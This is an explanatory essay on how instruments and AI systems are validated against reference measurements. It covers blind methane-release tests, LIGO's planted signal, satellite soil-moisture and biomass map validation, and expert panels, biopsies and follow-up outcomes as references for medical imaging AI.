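Pulse oximetry also has phantoms, which are electronic simulators that imitate the light signal from a finger. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* used a simulator to compare two systems and found no relationship between error and pulse strength, although a study of human volunteers had found such a relationship. The simulator presumably left out whatever makes a weak pulse hard to read in living tissue.

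The FDA is inconsistent about simulators. Its draft describes them as unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of saturation readings, because they may not represent everything in the body that affects the light. One page later, it recommends using one to check that accuracy when blood flow is poor, the condition in which the human data are most worrying.

Nor can a phantom test the mammogram model's five-year risk estimates, since nobody can plant a cancer that has yet to appear.

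### Controlled methane releases

Satellite operators sell estimates of how much methane is leaking from individual oil and gas sites. Methane is invisible, but it absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight reflected from the ground. Analysts look for a plume in the satellite's data, estimate how much methane it contains, and combine that with the wind speed to estimate the leak rate in tonnes per hour.

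A separate team tests them by venting methane through a flow meter while the satellite passes overhead. The analysts know where and when to look, but not how much gas is flowing or whether any is. The test is called single-blind because the people running the release know the amount.

In the Arizona desert, Evan Sherwin and colleagues ran the first such test of satellites. They report in *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (2023) that the analysts found 71% of the releases, which ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 tonnes per hour. Three-quarters of the estimated rates were within 50% of the metered value. They describe a later, larger test in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (2024). The analysts detected gas 46 times and missed it 41 times. They raised no false alarms in the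 34 cases when the valve was closed, and 55% of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate.

The detection rate depends heavily on how much gas the testers chose to release, so the drop between the two tests doesn't show that satellites got worse. The testers could have pushed the rate close to zero by making enough tiny releases. A more useful result is a curve showing the chance of detection at each release size. To produce one, testers have to concentrate their releases around the size where the instrument starts to fail, because releases it almost always or almost never detects add little information.

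Blinding matters because analysts must decide whether a faint streak is a plume or a patch of bright soil, where the plume ends, and which wind data to use. An analyst who knows that the meter read 2 tonnes per hour can sincerely believe that the choices giving 2 are the sensible ones. Without the closed-valve cases, an analyst who claimed to see methane every time would get a perfect score. Analysts must also commit to an answer for each usable pass before learning the true value, or they could report only the passes that went well.

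Testers can also look for the source of an error by releasing their measurements in stages. In the Arizona tests, teams first submitted estimates using whatever wind data they could find, then received wind measurements from the site and submitted again. If the second estimates are much better, inaccurate wind data caused much of the error in the first, and improving the satellite's sensor would not have removed that part.

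### The secret signal at LIGO

Physicists carried out a more elaborate blind test in 2010 at the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which looks for tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Nobody had yet detected such a distortion directly. A few people had permission to fake a signal by moving the detectors' mirrors, without telling the hundreds of colleagues who would analyse the data. Those colleagues knew this might happen, but not whether or when it had.

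In September 2010 the analysts found a signal that looked like two dense objects merging. It apparently came from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the "Big Dog". They calculated that noise alone would produce a coincidence this strong less than once in 7,000 years. They spent months checking the signal and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, at a meeting in California, the leaders opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

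The exercise tested not only the software but also how the collaboration decided which checks to run, how to settle disagreements and when the evidence was strong enough to publish. Its members would have behaved differently had they known the signal was planted. Because of the secrecy, though, they put months of work into a discovery that didn't exist. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, one of the first things people asked was whether it was another injection.

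Blinding matters less for a program that runs without human help and treats every file the same way, but few AI instruments work like that. Somebody usually chooses the version, the threshold and the images to exclude, and a radiologist may decide whether to believe the output. People also behave differently when they expect to find something. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which every second mammogram has a planted tumour will therefore overstate how well a radiologist working with a model would do in a clinic.

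### What 300 successes in a row prove

Suppose an instrument finds all 300 of the signals that a tester plants. Its miss rate might still not be zero. If it misses a share p of such signals, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An instrument that misses 1% of signals has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of detecting all 300 signals in a test. An instrument with a higher miss rate is even less likely to detect them all. If an instrument does detect all 300, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. In general, zero misses in n trials rules out miss rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

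| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A tester who gets one miss in 300 trials can't just extend the test to 473 and claim the original result. The plan has to fix the number of trials in advance or allow for the extra chances to pass. Dismissing the miss as a fluke and starting again is worse, since almost any instrument will eventually produce a run with no misses.

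By the same formula, the methane analysts' record of no false alarms in 34 cases rules out only false-alarm rates above about 8%. The actual limit is somewhat higher, because several teams analysed the same satellite passes. An operator who scans thousands of sites a day could still raise hundreds of false alarms. LIGO's one success in detecting a secretly injected signal rules out only miss rates above 95%. That injection tested the people and their procedures. To estimate how often they miss real signals, LIGO's analysts use a computer to add many simulated ones to recorded data.

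Related trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The FDA's 3,000 pairs of readings come from 150 people, and a device that reads high on someone's finger once will probably do so again. A common correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per person and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between people. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 3,000 pairs provide about as much information as 286 independent ones. Twenty artificial tumours planted in one woman's mammogram also need this kind of correction, because they are related trials too.

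A claim about several groups needs enough trials in each. To show that the miss rate is below 1% for each of three skin tones, a tester needs about 300 independent successes per group. Finding that many natural cases can take a long time. If one in 200 women screened has a detectable cancer, a tester would have to screen 60,000 women to find 300 cancers. Planting signals is much faster, but the resulting miss rate applies only to signals like the planted ones.

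### Signals that nobody thought to plant

Testers can plant only what they can imagine and produce. LIGO's fake signal came from the same theory of gravity that many of its search programs used to predict signals, so finding it was little evidence that those programs would notice something the theory didn't predict. Sherwin's team released gas in a desert, where the ground is bright and fairly uniform, and an analyst who does well there may do badly over forest, snow or sea. When researchers train an AI model to hold a hidden fact to test whether a detector can find it, they can't be sure that a model stores facts it picks up on its own in the same way.

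Testers can reduce this problem by asking people who did not build the instrument to design the signals. They can also copy real failures as users report them, repeating the test as the collection grows, and vary conditions that nobody expects to matter, such as the time of day or the make of scanner. But more trials can't make up for a condition that never varies. Testers who measured the steam point only in ordinary air could not have learned that the dust in it mattered, however many times they repeated their measurements.

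## Building ground truth for satellite products

Nobody can set the moisture of a thousand square kilometres of farmland the way a tester can release a known amount of methane under a passing satellite, so satellite teams have to build the reference value from many small measurements. That value has errors of its own, which account for part of any difference between it and the satellite's reading.

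### One probe in a thousand square kilometres

NASA's Soil Moisture Active Passive (SMAP) satellite has measured soil moisture since March 2015. Its sensor picks up the faint microwaves the ground gives off, which are weaker when the soil is wet. Software converts the signal into the volume of water per volume of soil in the top five centimetres, averaged over a cell about 36 kilometres across.

A probe in the ground samples only a few cubic centimetres. It might sit in a damp hollow, or under a shower that missed the rest of the cell, so even a perfect probe would usually disagree with the cell's average. In *Validation practices for satellite soil moisture retrievals*, Gruber, De Lannoy and colleagues (2020) call such differences, which come from real variation in the soil, representativeness error. A probe with a general-purpose calibration is accurate to 0.02 or 0.03 m³/m³ (two or three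 percentage points of water by volume), and calibrating it for its own site can reduce the error to below 0.005. Representativeness error can easily be larger than either figure, so better probes can remove only part of the disagreement.

Depth causes a similar problem. Most of the probes NASA uses lie flat at five centimetres and sense the soil from about three to seven centimetres down, so they miss the surface layer, which dries first after rain. In farmland, people often install probes beside the field to keep them away from machinery, so the probes may not be in the soil where the crop grows.

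The sensor's laboratory calibration can't replace the probes because, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), the traceability chain breaks when a satellite goes into space. Gruber and colleagues give two reasons. A footprint covers such a mixture of terrain, climate and vegetation that no laboratory can reproduce all the conditions. And calculating how the sensor's errors affect the final estimate requires a model of soil and plants, but the calculation leaves out the model's own errors.

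A lone probe is still useful for checking whether a satellite follows changes over time, because soils several kilometres apart tend to get wetter and drier together. But its long-term average may be far from the cell's, so it is a poor check on whether the satellite reads too high.

### Subtracting the probe's share of the error

Suppose that, after a tester removes any constant offset, a satellite and a single station typically differ by 0.055 m³/m³, and that the station's sampling error is 0.035. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up to the square of the difference, so

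satellite error = √(0.055² − 0.035²) = √0.0018 ≈ 0.042

In *Estimating Spatial Sampling Errors in Coarse-Scale Soil Moisture Estimates*, Miralles, Crow and Cosh apply this formula to real stations. They estimate the station's share by triple collocation, which compares three data sources whose errors are assumed to be independent. They tested the method in four American watersheds with at least 20 probes each. They treated each probe in turn as the only one, estimated its sampling error, and compared that estimate with the error calculated from the whole network. The estimates were typically off by about 0.006.

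Even an error that small can affect whether a satellite meets its accuracy target. If the station's sampling error is between 0.029 and 0.041, the satellite's error could be anywhere from 0.037 to 0.047, a range that includes SMAP's target of 0.04.

The assumption of independence matters more. A microwave sensor is most sensitive to the centre of its footprint. If the probe is also at the centre, a storm there will make both read higher than the cell's true average, and the shared error will cancel when the tester subtracts one reading from the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors, the satellite's error in the example would be 0.054, almost a third higher than the formula gives.

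### Densely instrumented sites

SMAP's main references are "core validation sites", where local researchers run many probes inside one satellite cell. To qualify at the full 36-kilometre scale, a site needed at least about eight probes spread across the cell. The researchers also had to show that the probes were calibrated and had worked consistently for some time. Fifteen sites provide data at about this scale, seven of them in the United States. All are on grassland, cropland or shrubland.

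Upscaling turns the probe readings into one value for the cell. A plain average gives too much weight to places where probes are close together, so the SMAP team usually weights each probe by the share of the cell that is nearer to it than to any other probe. Suppose three probes in a wet valley each read 0.30 and are together nearest to 20% of the cell, while a fourth, on drier ground, reads 0.15 and is nearest to the other 80%. The plain average is 0.26 and the weighted average is 0.18, a difference of twice SMAP's error target. The weighted average is probably better, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether the fourth probe is typical of the 80% it represents.

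The minimum of eight probes now looks too low. The team had calculated it for 70% confidence, and when it repeated the calculation for 90% confidence and slightly more variable soil, the minimum rose to 30. Researchers also added between 19 and 34 temporary probes at each of four sites for a season. Readings from the temporary and permanent networks rose and fell together, but their averages differed by 0.009 to 0.034. Even a dense site's estimate of the absolute amount of water can therefore be off by almost as much as the error allowed for the satellite.

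### SMAP's results against its target

NASA required SMAP's error to be no more than 0.04 m³/m³, on average, across the areas that the requirement covers. The figure is the standard deviation of the error, which testers calculate by removing the average difference between satellite and site:

error after removing bias = √(total error² − average difference²)

A satellite that always read 0.10 too high could therefore meet the target. The choice is understandable, since the sites' own absolute readings are unreliable, but it means that meeting the target doesn't show that a satellite's absolute readings are accurate.

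Over the first six years, the average measured error across the sites was 0.038 m³/m³ for the standard version of the software and 0.036 m³/m³ for an alternative version. Both figures include the sites' own errors, so the satellite's error is probably somewhat smaller. The alternative version's results varied widely between sites.

| Site | Error after removing bias | Average difference (satellite minus site) | Total error |
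|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grassland | 0.025 | +0.001 | 0.025 |
| Georgia, crops and natural vegetation | 0.040 | +0.040 | 0.057 |
| Iowa, cropland | 0.040 | −0.046 | 0.062 |
| Carman in Canada, cropland | 0.051 | −0.069 | 0.085 |
| Average of all 15 sites | 0.036 | −0.009 | 0.045 |

Even after the bias is removed, the error is above 0.04 at four of the 15 sites, and the average total error is above 0.04 too. The average difference is only −0.009 because sites where the satellite reads too high offset sites where it reads too low. The overall pass therefore gives a farmer in Carman little assurance that the satellite can tell them how much water is in their soil.

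The team also found that the average difference varies with the amount of clay in the soil. This could be because clay causes errors in the satellite's readings, because it changes how water is distributed between the surface and the depth of the probes, or because clay-rich sites happen to have badly placed probes. The comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations.

The requirement doesn't apply to cities, wetlands, permanent ice or dense vegetation. ESA's soil moisture satellite, SMOS, has similar limits. ESA (2022) found that it performs better where there is less forest, water, ice and steep ground, and used the results to recommend areas for validation. A tester who uses only those areas will learn only how the satellite performs in good conditions, like a manufacturer who tests oximeters only on warm hands.

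Gruber and colleagues say that nobody has yet defined meaningful accuracy requirements for the uses of satellite soil moisture data, so a flood forecaster or an irrigation company still has to work out whether an error of 0.04 is small enough.

Smaller cells are harder to validate. After SMAP's radar failed in July 2015, the team combined SMAP's data with radar images from another satellite to produce estimates for three-kilometre cells. Only eight sites could supply reference data at that scale, some with very few probes, and the results were widely scattered. To show that the extra detail is real, a tester has to know how much wetter one small cell is than its neighbour. That requires accurate absolute levels, which probe networks measure worst. Anyone who uses a learned model to sharpen coarse satellite data will face the same difficulty.

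### Validation stages and fiducial reference measurements

The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which coordinates the work of space agencies, uses five stages to grade how thoroughly satellite products have been validated. It lists the stage each type of product has reached.

| Stage | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | New, untested products |
| 1 | Comparisons at a small set of places and times, typically fewer than 30 | Snow, heat output of fires |
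| 2 | Comparisons at a larger set, consistency checks around the world, and peer-reviewed results | Biomass, evapotranspiration |
| 3 | Well-quantified uncertainty under conditions that represent the whole world, using agreed methods | Burned area, land surface temperature |
| 4 | Stage 3 results, updated for new versions and as the record grows | Soil moisture, land cover |

The stages describe the evidence about a product's accuracy and set no maximum error. A product with large errors could reach Stage 4 if its developers measured them well and kept the measurements up to date. A new land cover map also does not start at Stage 4 just because others have reached it.

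Regular updates help because instruments change. SMAP stopped measuring for about five weeks in the summer of 2019. The core sites were still sending data when it restarted, so the team could check straight away that its accuracy had not changed. NASA (2026) reports that periodic validation has continued through the mission's first decade.

Stage 4 also calls for fiducial reference measurements. CEOS (2026) defines these as independent, fully characterised and traceable measurements suited to a class of satellite sensor, with a detailed uncertainty budget that itemises every source of error. For soil moisture, ESA's *Project overview description and objectives* includes the probe's calibration, installation and wear over the years in the budget, along with how well the probe represents the satellite's footprint, so a laboratory certificate for the probe covers only part of it.

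The budget has to be independent of the satellite. If a network's operators judged their probes by how well they matched SMAP, they might discard the ones that had detected SMAP's mistakes. The remaining probes would then agree with the satellite because of how the operators had chosen them.

CEOS now describes fiducial measurements as a prerequisite for Stage 4, although its published definition of the stage requires them only "if available". Its recent review found that most of its recommended sites do not yet fully follow the guidelines, especially on traceability and uncertainty. ESA (2023) reports that most organisations supplying ground-based soil moisture data give no information about its uncertainty. Fiducial measurement is also hard to apply to categories such as land cover, because there is no standard unit of wetland to trace a label back to.

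### A biomass map that failed far from its training data

SMAP's software starts from the physics of microwaves and soil, but many maps of forest biomass, canopy height and land cover come from learned instruments, which developers train on places where they know the answer and then apply everywhere else. In random cross-validation, a common test of these instruments, developers set aside a random tenth of the known places, train on the rest, and repeat until every place has been in the test set once.

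In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how misleading random cross-validation can be. They grouped forestry records of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, then trained a model to estimate the biomass in each square from satellite images, climate and terrain. Under random cross-validation, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare.

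They then divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and tested the model on clusters it had not trained on. It explained only 14% of the variation, and its typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Guessing the average biomass every time gave an error of 82 tonnes.

The reason is that nearby forests are alike. In these data, the similarity extended to about 120 kilometres, and a randomly chosen test square usually had training squares close by. A model could score well by estimating a square's rough location and predicting a value typical of the area. When Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within 50 kilometres of each test square, the model explained about 15% of the variation, and beyond 100 kilometres it explained almost none. A model given only map coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite images and climate data. A standard check for geographical patterns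 in the model's errors had shown nothing wrong.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that testing a map only on places far from the training data, known as spatial cross-validation, replaces one bias with another. A map's accuracy is its average over the whole area, including places near the training data. Spatial cross-validation leaves those places out, and often tests the model on climates or soils it has not seen.

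They demonstrated this with a simulation that treated an existing biomass map of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate any new map's error exactly. In each run, they drew 500 training squares, built a map from them and estimated its error in several ways. They did 500 runs for each of three sampling layouts. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error under every layout. Random cross-validation was nearly right when the training squares were spread across the region, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Only a separate random sample of test squares gave the correct error on average under all three layouts.

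The simulation's "true" map was made partly from images taken by MODIS, a NASA satellite sensor, and the new models used MODIS data too, so their task may have been easier than modeling real forest. That could affect the size of the errors, but it doesn't undermine the argument that a random sample represents the map, unlike a set of remote places.

Each paper is persuasive about something different. The central African plots were in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues' own results show that random cross-validation is too optimistic for such data. So 53% was probably too high for the map as a whole, and 14% may well have been too low. Wadoux and colleagues say that Ploton's team did not evaluate how strongly biomass is related to the model's inputs, but the model that used only coordinates is evidence about this, and it suggests that the satellite images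 added little. The results by distance are also useful to someone whose forest is 100 kilometres from the nearest training plot, because the map's accuracy there may be much worse than its average.

### Probability sampling

Wadoux and colleagues recommend probability sampling, in which the tester chooses test locations by a random procedure that gives every place on the map a known, nonzero chance of selection. The resulting estimate of average error is unbiased even if neighbouring places are alike, because the lack of bias depends on how the tester drew the sample, not on a theory of how forests vary.

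Places need not all have the same chance of being sampled. Suppose a land cover map labels 2% of a country as wetland. A simple random sample of 1,000 points would include only about 20 in the mapped wetland. The tester instead draws 500 points from the mapped wetland and 500 from everywhere else, then finds out what is actually at each point.

| Map label | Share of country | Points with the correct label | Points that are really wetland |
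|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 2% | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Other | 98% | 450 of 500 | 5 of 500 |

Counting correct points gives an accuracy of 75%, which is wrong because the tester deliberately oversampled wetland. Weighting each group by its share of the country gives 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 90%, or 89.4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points.

The same sample corrects the map's estimate of wetland area. Real wetland covers 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.2% of the country, close to the 2% on the map. But the map correctly labels only 1.2 of those 2.2 percentage points. It misses nearly half of the real wetland, and its total is close only because it also counts other land as wetland. The five sample points where the map missed wetland have a large effect on the estimate because each represents so much land. Because there are so few of them, the margin of error on the 2.2%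 is almost a full percentage point, and a conservation agency would need a bigger sample.

Getting the reference values is the hard part. A random point may be on private land or several days' walk into a forest, and if the tester skips such points, the sample no longer represents places like these. Labelling points from detailed aerial photographs is cheaper, but the people doing it make mistakes. Choosing the points at random doesn't correct these mistakes, and the calculation above treats the labels as correct.

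### Map validation in 2025 and 2026

Developers are releasing more and more land cover maps with ten-metre detail. Niro (2026) reports in *Land Product Validation (LPV) sub-group report* that the maps are still hard to compare because developers assess quality in such different ways. In November 2025, CEOS published a protocol of nearly 200 pages on assessing the accuracy of land cover maps and estimating areas from them, which updates guidelines from 2006. Specialists in burned area have a draft protocol but still disagree about sample sizes and which accuracy measures to use. CarbonBench, a new benchmark for models that estimate how much carbon plants take up, uses data from 567 measuring stations to test whether a model works in ecosystems and regions it wasn't trained on.

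Biomass remains at Stage 2. The GEO-TREES project plans a reference system of 100 forest sites, 60 tropical and 40 temperate. In early 2026, a team scanned forests in Ghana with ground-based lasers to help validate ESA's Biomass satellite. Sites like these could provide much better reference values than ordinary forestry plots. But if researchers choose the sites for easy access or long records, the average error at the 100 sites will be a biased estimate of the error across the world's forests, however carefully they measure each tree.

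## Building reference standards for medical imaging AI

Doctors can't cut tissue from randomly chosen healthy people the way mapmakers can send people to randomly chosen points in a forest. To test an AI system that reads medical images, developers have to use one of three imperfect references: the opinion of an expert panel, an invasive test such as a biopsy, or what later happens to the patient.

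| Reference | Main cost | Who is left out | What agreement with it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Several specialists' time for each case | Patients whose images are too poor to grade | The AI gives the answer that such a panel would give |
| Biopsy or other invasive test | Risk and discomfort for the patient | People whom doctors had no reason to test | The AI detects disease that is present now, in patients like those tested |
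| Later outcomes | Years of follow-up | People who move away or stop attending | Predicted risks match what happens in groups like those followed |

The references can overlap. A pathologist still has to read a biopsy, so a tissue reference may have the weaknesses of a panel.

### AIM-NASH and its panel

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a liver disease in which a build-up of fat leads to inflammation and scarring. In drug trials, pathologists grade liver biopsies for four features: fat, inflammation, swollen or "ballooned" cells, and scarring. The grades help decide who can join a trial and whether the drug worked, but pathologists often disagree about them. Regulators and researchers have proposed using panels of pathologists, but according to the developers' paper *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, few trials have adopted them and there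 is no standard way to run them.

AIM-NASH, made by the company PathAI, proposes the four grades for a pathologist to accept or reject. In 2025, European and American regulators qualified it, meaning they accepted it for use in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the main test, which used 1,501 samples from three trials. Two expert pathologists graded each sample. If they disagreed, a third broke the tie without knowing what the disagreement was. PathAI treated the resulting grades as the truth. At least three other pathologists graded each sample on their own.

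The testers measured agreement with the panel using weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

| Feature | Individual pathologists | Pathologists using AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooned cells | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
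| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The tool would pass if pathologists using it did no more than 0.1 worse than individual pathologists on every feature. They met that standard and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning. When the FDA announced its own qualification of the tool that December, it described the agreement more cautiously as "similar" to that of individual pathologists (FDA, 2025).

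PathAI also tested whether the tool gives consistent grades. Five runs on the same image files gave identical grades, which is little evidence of precision. When technicians rescanned the same slides on the same scanner on three different days, the grades matched 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With different scanners and operators at three sites, they matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI aimed to show that the true rate across sites was above 85% for every feature, but succeeded only for ballooning. Still, pairs of pathologists gave the same grade only 45% to 70% of the time. Consistent grades are valuable in a drug trial even if they are biased, because much of a constant bias cancels when researchers compare the drug and placebo groups.

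### Beating the people who define the truth

A tool can beat individual pathologists even when pathologists define the right answer, because a single pathologist is a noisy guide to what pathologists think on average. AIM-NASH learned from the grades of ten pathologists, and its training estimated each one's personal bias so that the finished tool could leave it out.

Suppose, for simplicity, that pathologists' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6 grades, and that a panel averages three opinions. The standard deviation of the panel's error is then 0.6/√3, or 0.35 grades. A pathologist outside the panel will typically differ from it by √(0.6² + 0.35²), or 0.69, while a tool that exactly reproduces the average opinion of all pathologists will typically differ by only 0.35. If every pathologist also grades half a grade too high, neither figure changes, because the pathologist,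 the tool and the panel all share the bias.

Beating individual pathologists therefore means predicting a panel's verdict better than one pathologist can, which doesn't show that the tool judges the disease better than the profession does. In another of PathAI's tests, three pathologists looked for ballooned cells in small areas of tissue. All three saw them in only 55% of the areas where at least one did. One pathologist was counting a type of cell that neither the other two nor the tool counted as ballooned. A panel can outvote a pathologist who does this, but the vote doesn't establish who is right.

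Panels also disagree with each other. The European Medicines Agency cites a study of 100 biopsies in which the kappa between two panels was 0.46 for inflammation, 0.51 for ballooning, 0.71 for scarring and 0.83 for fat. AIM-NASH did about as well as a second panel on inflammation and ballooning, and worse on scarring and fat. The samples differed, so this comparison is rough, but it matters more than the comparison with individual pathologists, because a single pathologist using AIM-NASH is supposed to replace the panel.

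Pathologists who used the tool agreed with one another almost perfectly, with kappas of at least 0.91. Some of that agreement came from the rules, which let a pathologist reject a grade only if it was at least two points off. When the pathologist and the tool differed by one point, as they did in 15% to 22% of cases, the tool's grade stood. This is also why the last two columns of the table are nearly identical.

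Finished drug trials provide a check that depends less on the panel. In a trial of the drug resmetirom, AIM-NASH's grades showed that the disease had resolved without worse scarring in 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo. The trial's own pathologist had found 25% and 6%. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, AIM-NASH's grades showed a statistically significant benefit that the pathologists' grades had not. Less noisy grading could explain the difference, since a tool with no information about who received the drug can't favour it. But chance could explain it too, and only independent evidence that pegbelfermin works would make less noisy grading a much more likely explanation.

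Human judges were also the reference in AI ECHO INSIGHT, a trial of AI-drafted reports on heart ultrasounds. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists who reviewed the drafts couldn't tell which ones the AI had written. This is good evidence that the drafts are usable, but two reports can look equally professional and contain the same mistake.

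### How an imperfect reference penalises a better instrument

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the reference standard detects 80% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 95% of the healthy ones (its specificity). It therefore labels 160 ill patients and 40 healthy ones as ill, and 760 healthy patients and 40 ill ones as healthy.

Now suppose an AI gets all 1,000 patients right. It agrees with the reference on 160 of the 200 patients the reference labels ill, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. It agrees on 760 of the 800 labeled healthy, so its measured specificity is 95%. The test counts each of the reference's 80 mistakes as an error by the AI, so the perfect AI gets the same scores as the reference.

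| AI system | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% and 100% | 80% and 95% |
| As accurate as the reference, with unrelated mistakes | 80% and 95% | 65% and 91% |
| Copies the reference, including its mistakes | 80% and 95% | 100% and 100% |

If the reference's mistakes are random, no AI can predict them, so none can beat a perfect AI on both measures. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as missing small tumours, an AI trained on similar labels can learn the pattern and score higher than a more accurate AI that finds those tumours.

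The measurement error grows as the disease gets rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same reference labels 40 of them and about 48 healthy people as ill. The perfect AI's measured sensitivity falls to 46%, although the AI hasn't changed.

Testers can apply a better test to the cases where the AI and the reference disagree. In the first example, it would show that the perfect AI was right in all 80. Testers also need to check some cases where the two agree, or they will miss the mistakes that the AI and the reference share. Where no better test exists, statistical methods can sometimes estimate the error rates of both the AI and the reference, given assumptions about how their errors are related.

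### Biopsies and verification bias

A biopsy usually gives much better evidence of cancer than an opinion about an image, because a pathologist can examine the cells. But doctors mostly biopsy people who already look ill, which introduces an error called verification bias. In an invented example, an AI reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. Doctors biopsy every woman the AI flags and a tenth of the others.

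| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and biopsied | 70 | 930 |
| Not flagged, but biopsied | 3 | 897 |
| Not flagged and not biopsied | 27 | 8,073 |

The AI's true sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 91%. A tester who counts only biopsied women will calculate a sensitivity of 70/73, or 96%, and a specificity of 897/1,827, or 49%. The calculated sensitivity is too high because most of the women whose cancers the AI missed were not biopsied.

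Weighting can correct this, as it did for the oversampled wetland on the land cover map. Each unflagged woman who had a biopsy counts as ten, so the three missed cancers become 30, and the estimated sensitivity is 70%. But the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. It would be 78% with two missed cancers and 64% with four.

The correction also assumes that the unflagged women who had biopsies were typical of all unflagged women. If doctors chose them because they had lumps, this group might include 12 of the 30 missed cancers. Weighting would count those 12 as 120, and the estimated sensitivity would drop to 37%. Choosing the women at random would solve the problem, but few ethics committees would approve biopsies of women who appear healthy.

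Selection also affected the AIM-NASH test. Its samples came from trials of people with suspected or confirmed liver disease, and fewer than 1% showed no scarring. PathAI could not show that pathologists using the tool stayed within 0.1 of individual pathologists when separating absent or mild scarring from worse scarring. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the tool would grade healthy livers.

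### Clairity Breast and five years of outcomes

Follow-up can provide a reference for women who never have a biopsy, since a clear mammogram years later is good evidence that they had no cancer at the time of an earlier one. It is also the only reference for predictions of future cancer, such as those from Clairity Breast, a model that estimates five-year risk from a mammogram alone. The FDA authorised the model in May 2025 under the name Allix5 (FDA, 2025).

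The FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, describes a study of 77,511 past mammograms from 44,112 women at five clinics that had supplied no training data. The developers ran the model on the mammograms and checked the records for later cancers. Because the images were old, they didn't have to wait five years for results, and no doctor had acted on the scores. If women with high scores had taken preventive drugs, some of the predicted cancers might never have appeared, and the model would have looked less accurate than it was. Anyone who monitors the model now that clinics can use it will have to deal with this problem.

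A mammogram counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within five years, and as negative if the woman had a clear mammogram or biopsy at least five years later. Some women met neither condition, for instance because they had stopped attending screening. The analysts gave each of these women a probability of cancer, estimated from the timing of clear scans and diagnoses, instead of assuming she was healthy. Such estimates are reliable only if women who drop out have about the same risk as similar women who stay.

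The main measure of discrimination was the AUC, roughly the chance that a woman who develops cancer has a higher score than a woman who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.72, against a target of 0.64 based on older risk models. But 439 of the mammograms came from women whose scans had looked suspicious and who had a confirmed cancer diagnosis within 90 days. These made up less than 1% of the mammograms but about a quarter of those followed by cancer. Without them the AUC was 0.66, so part of the model's success came from detecting tumours that were already there. A different test is needed to find out whether it also relied on shortcuts in the images.

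The developers then sorted the mammograms into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared each group's average prediction with its observed cancer rate. Five of the ten groups appear here.

| Group | Predicted, all women | Observed, all women | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
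| Eighth | 3.6% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Ninth | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Highest tenth | 9.1% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 5.7% |

The prediction for the highest of the ten groups looks almost perfect among all women, but it is three percentage points too high among women without current cancer. The model still passed its calibration test for women without current cancer because the test required the errors to be acceptable on average across the ten groups.

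The FDA reasoned that the overestimate may not matter much, because guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention above 1.7% or 3%, and a woman whose real risk is 5.7% is over both limits. It required a warning about scores above 5%. Its reasoning is sound for a yes-or-no decision about extra screening, but less so for a woman weighing her exact risk against the side effects of a preventive drug.

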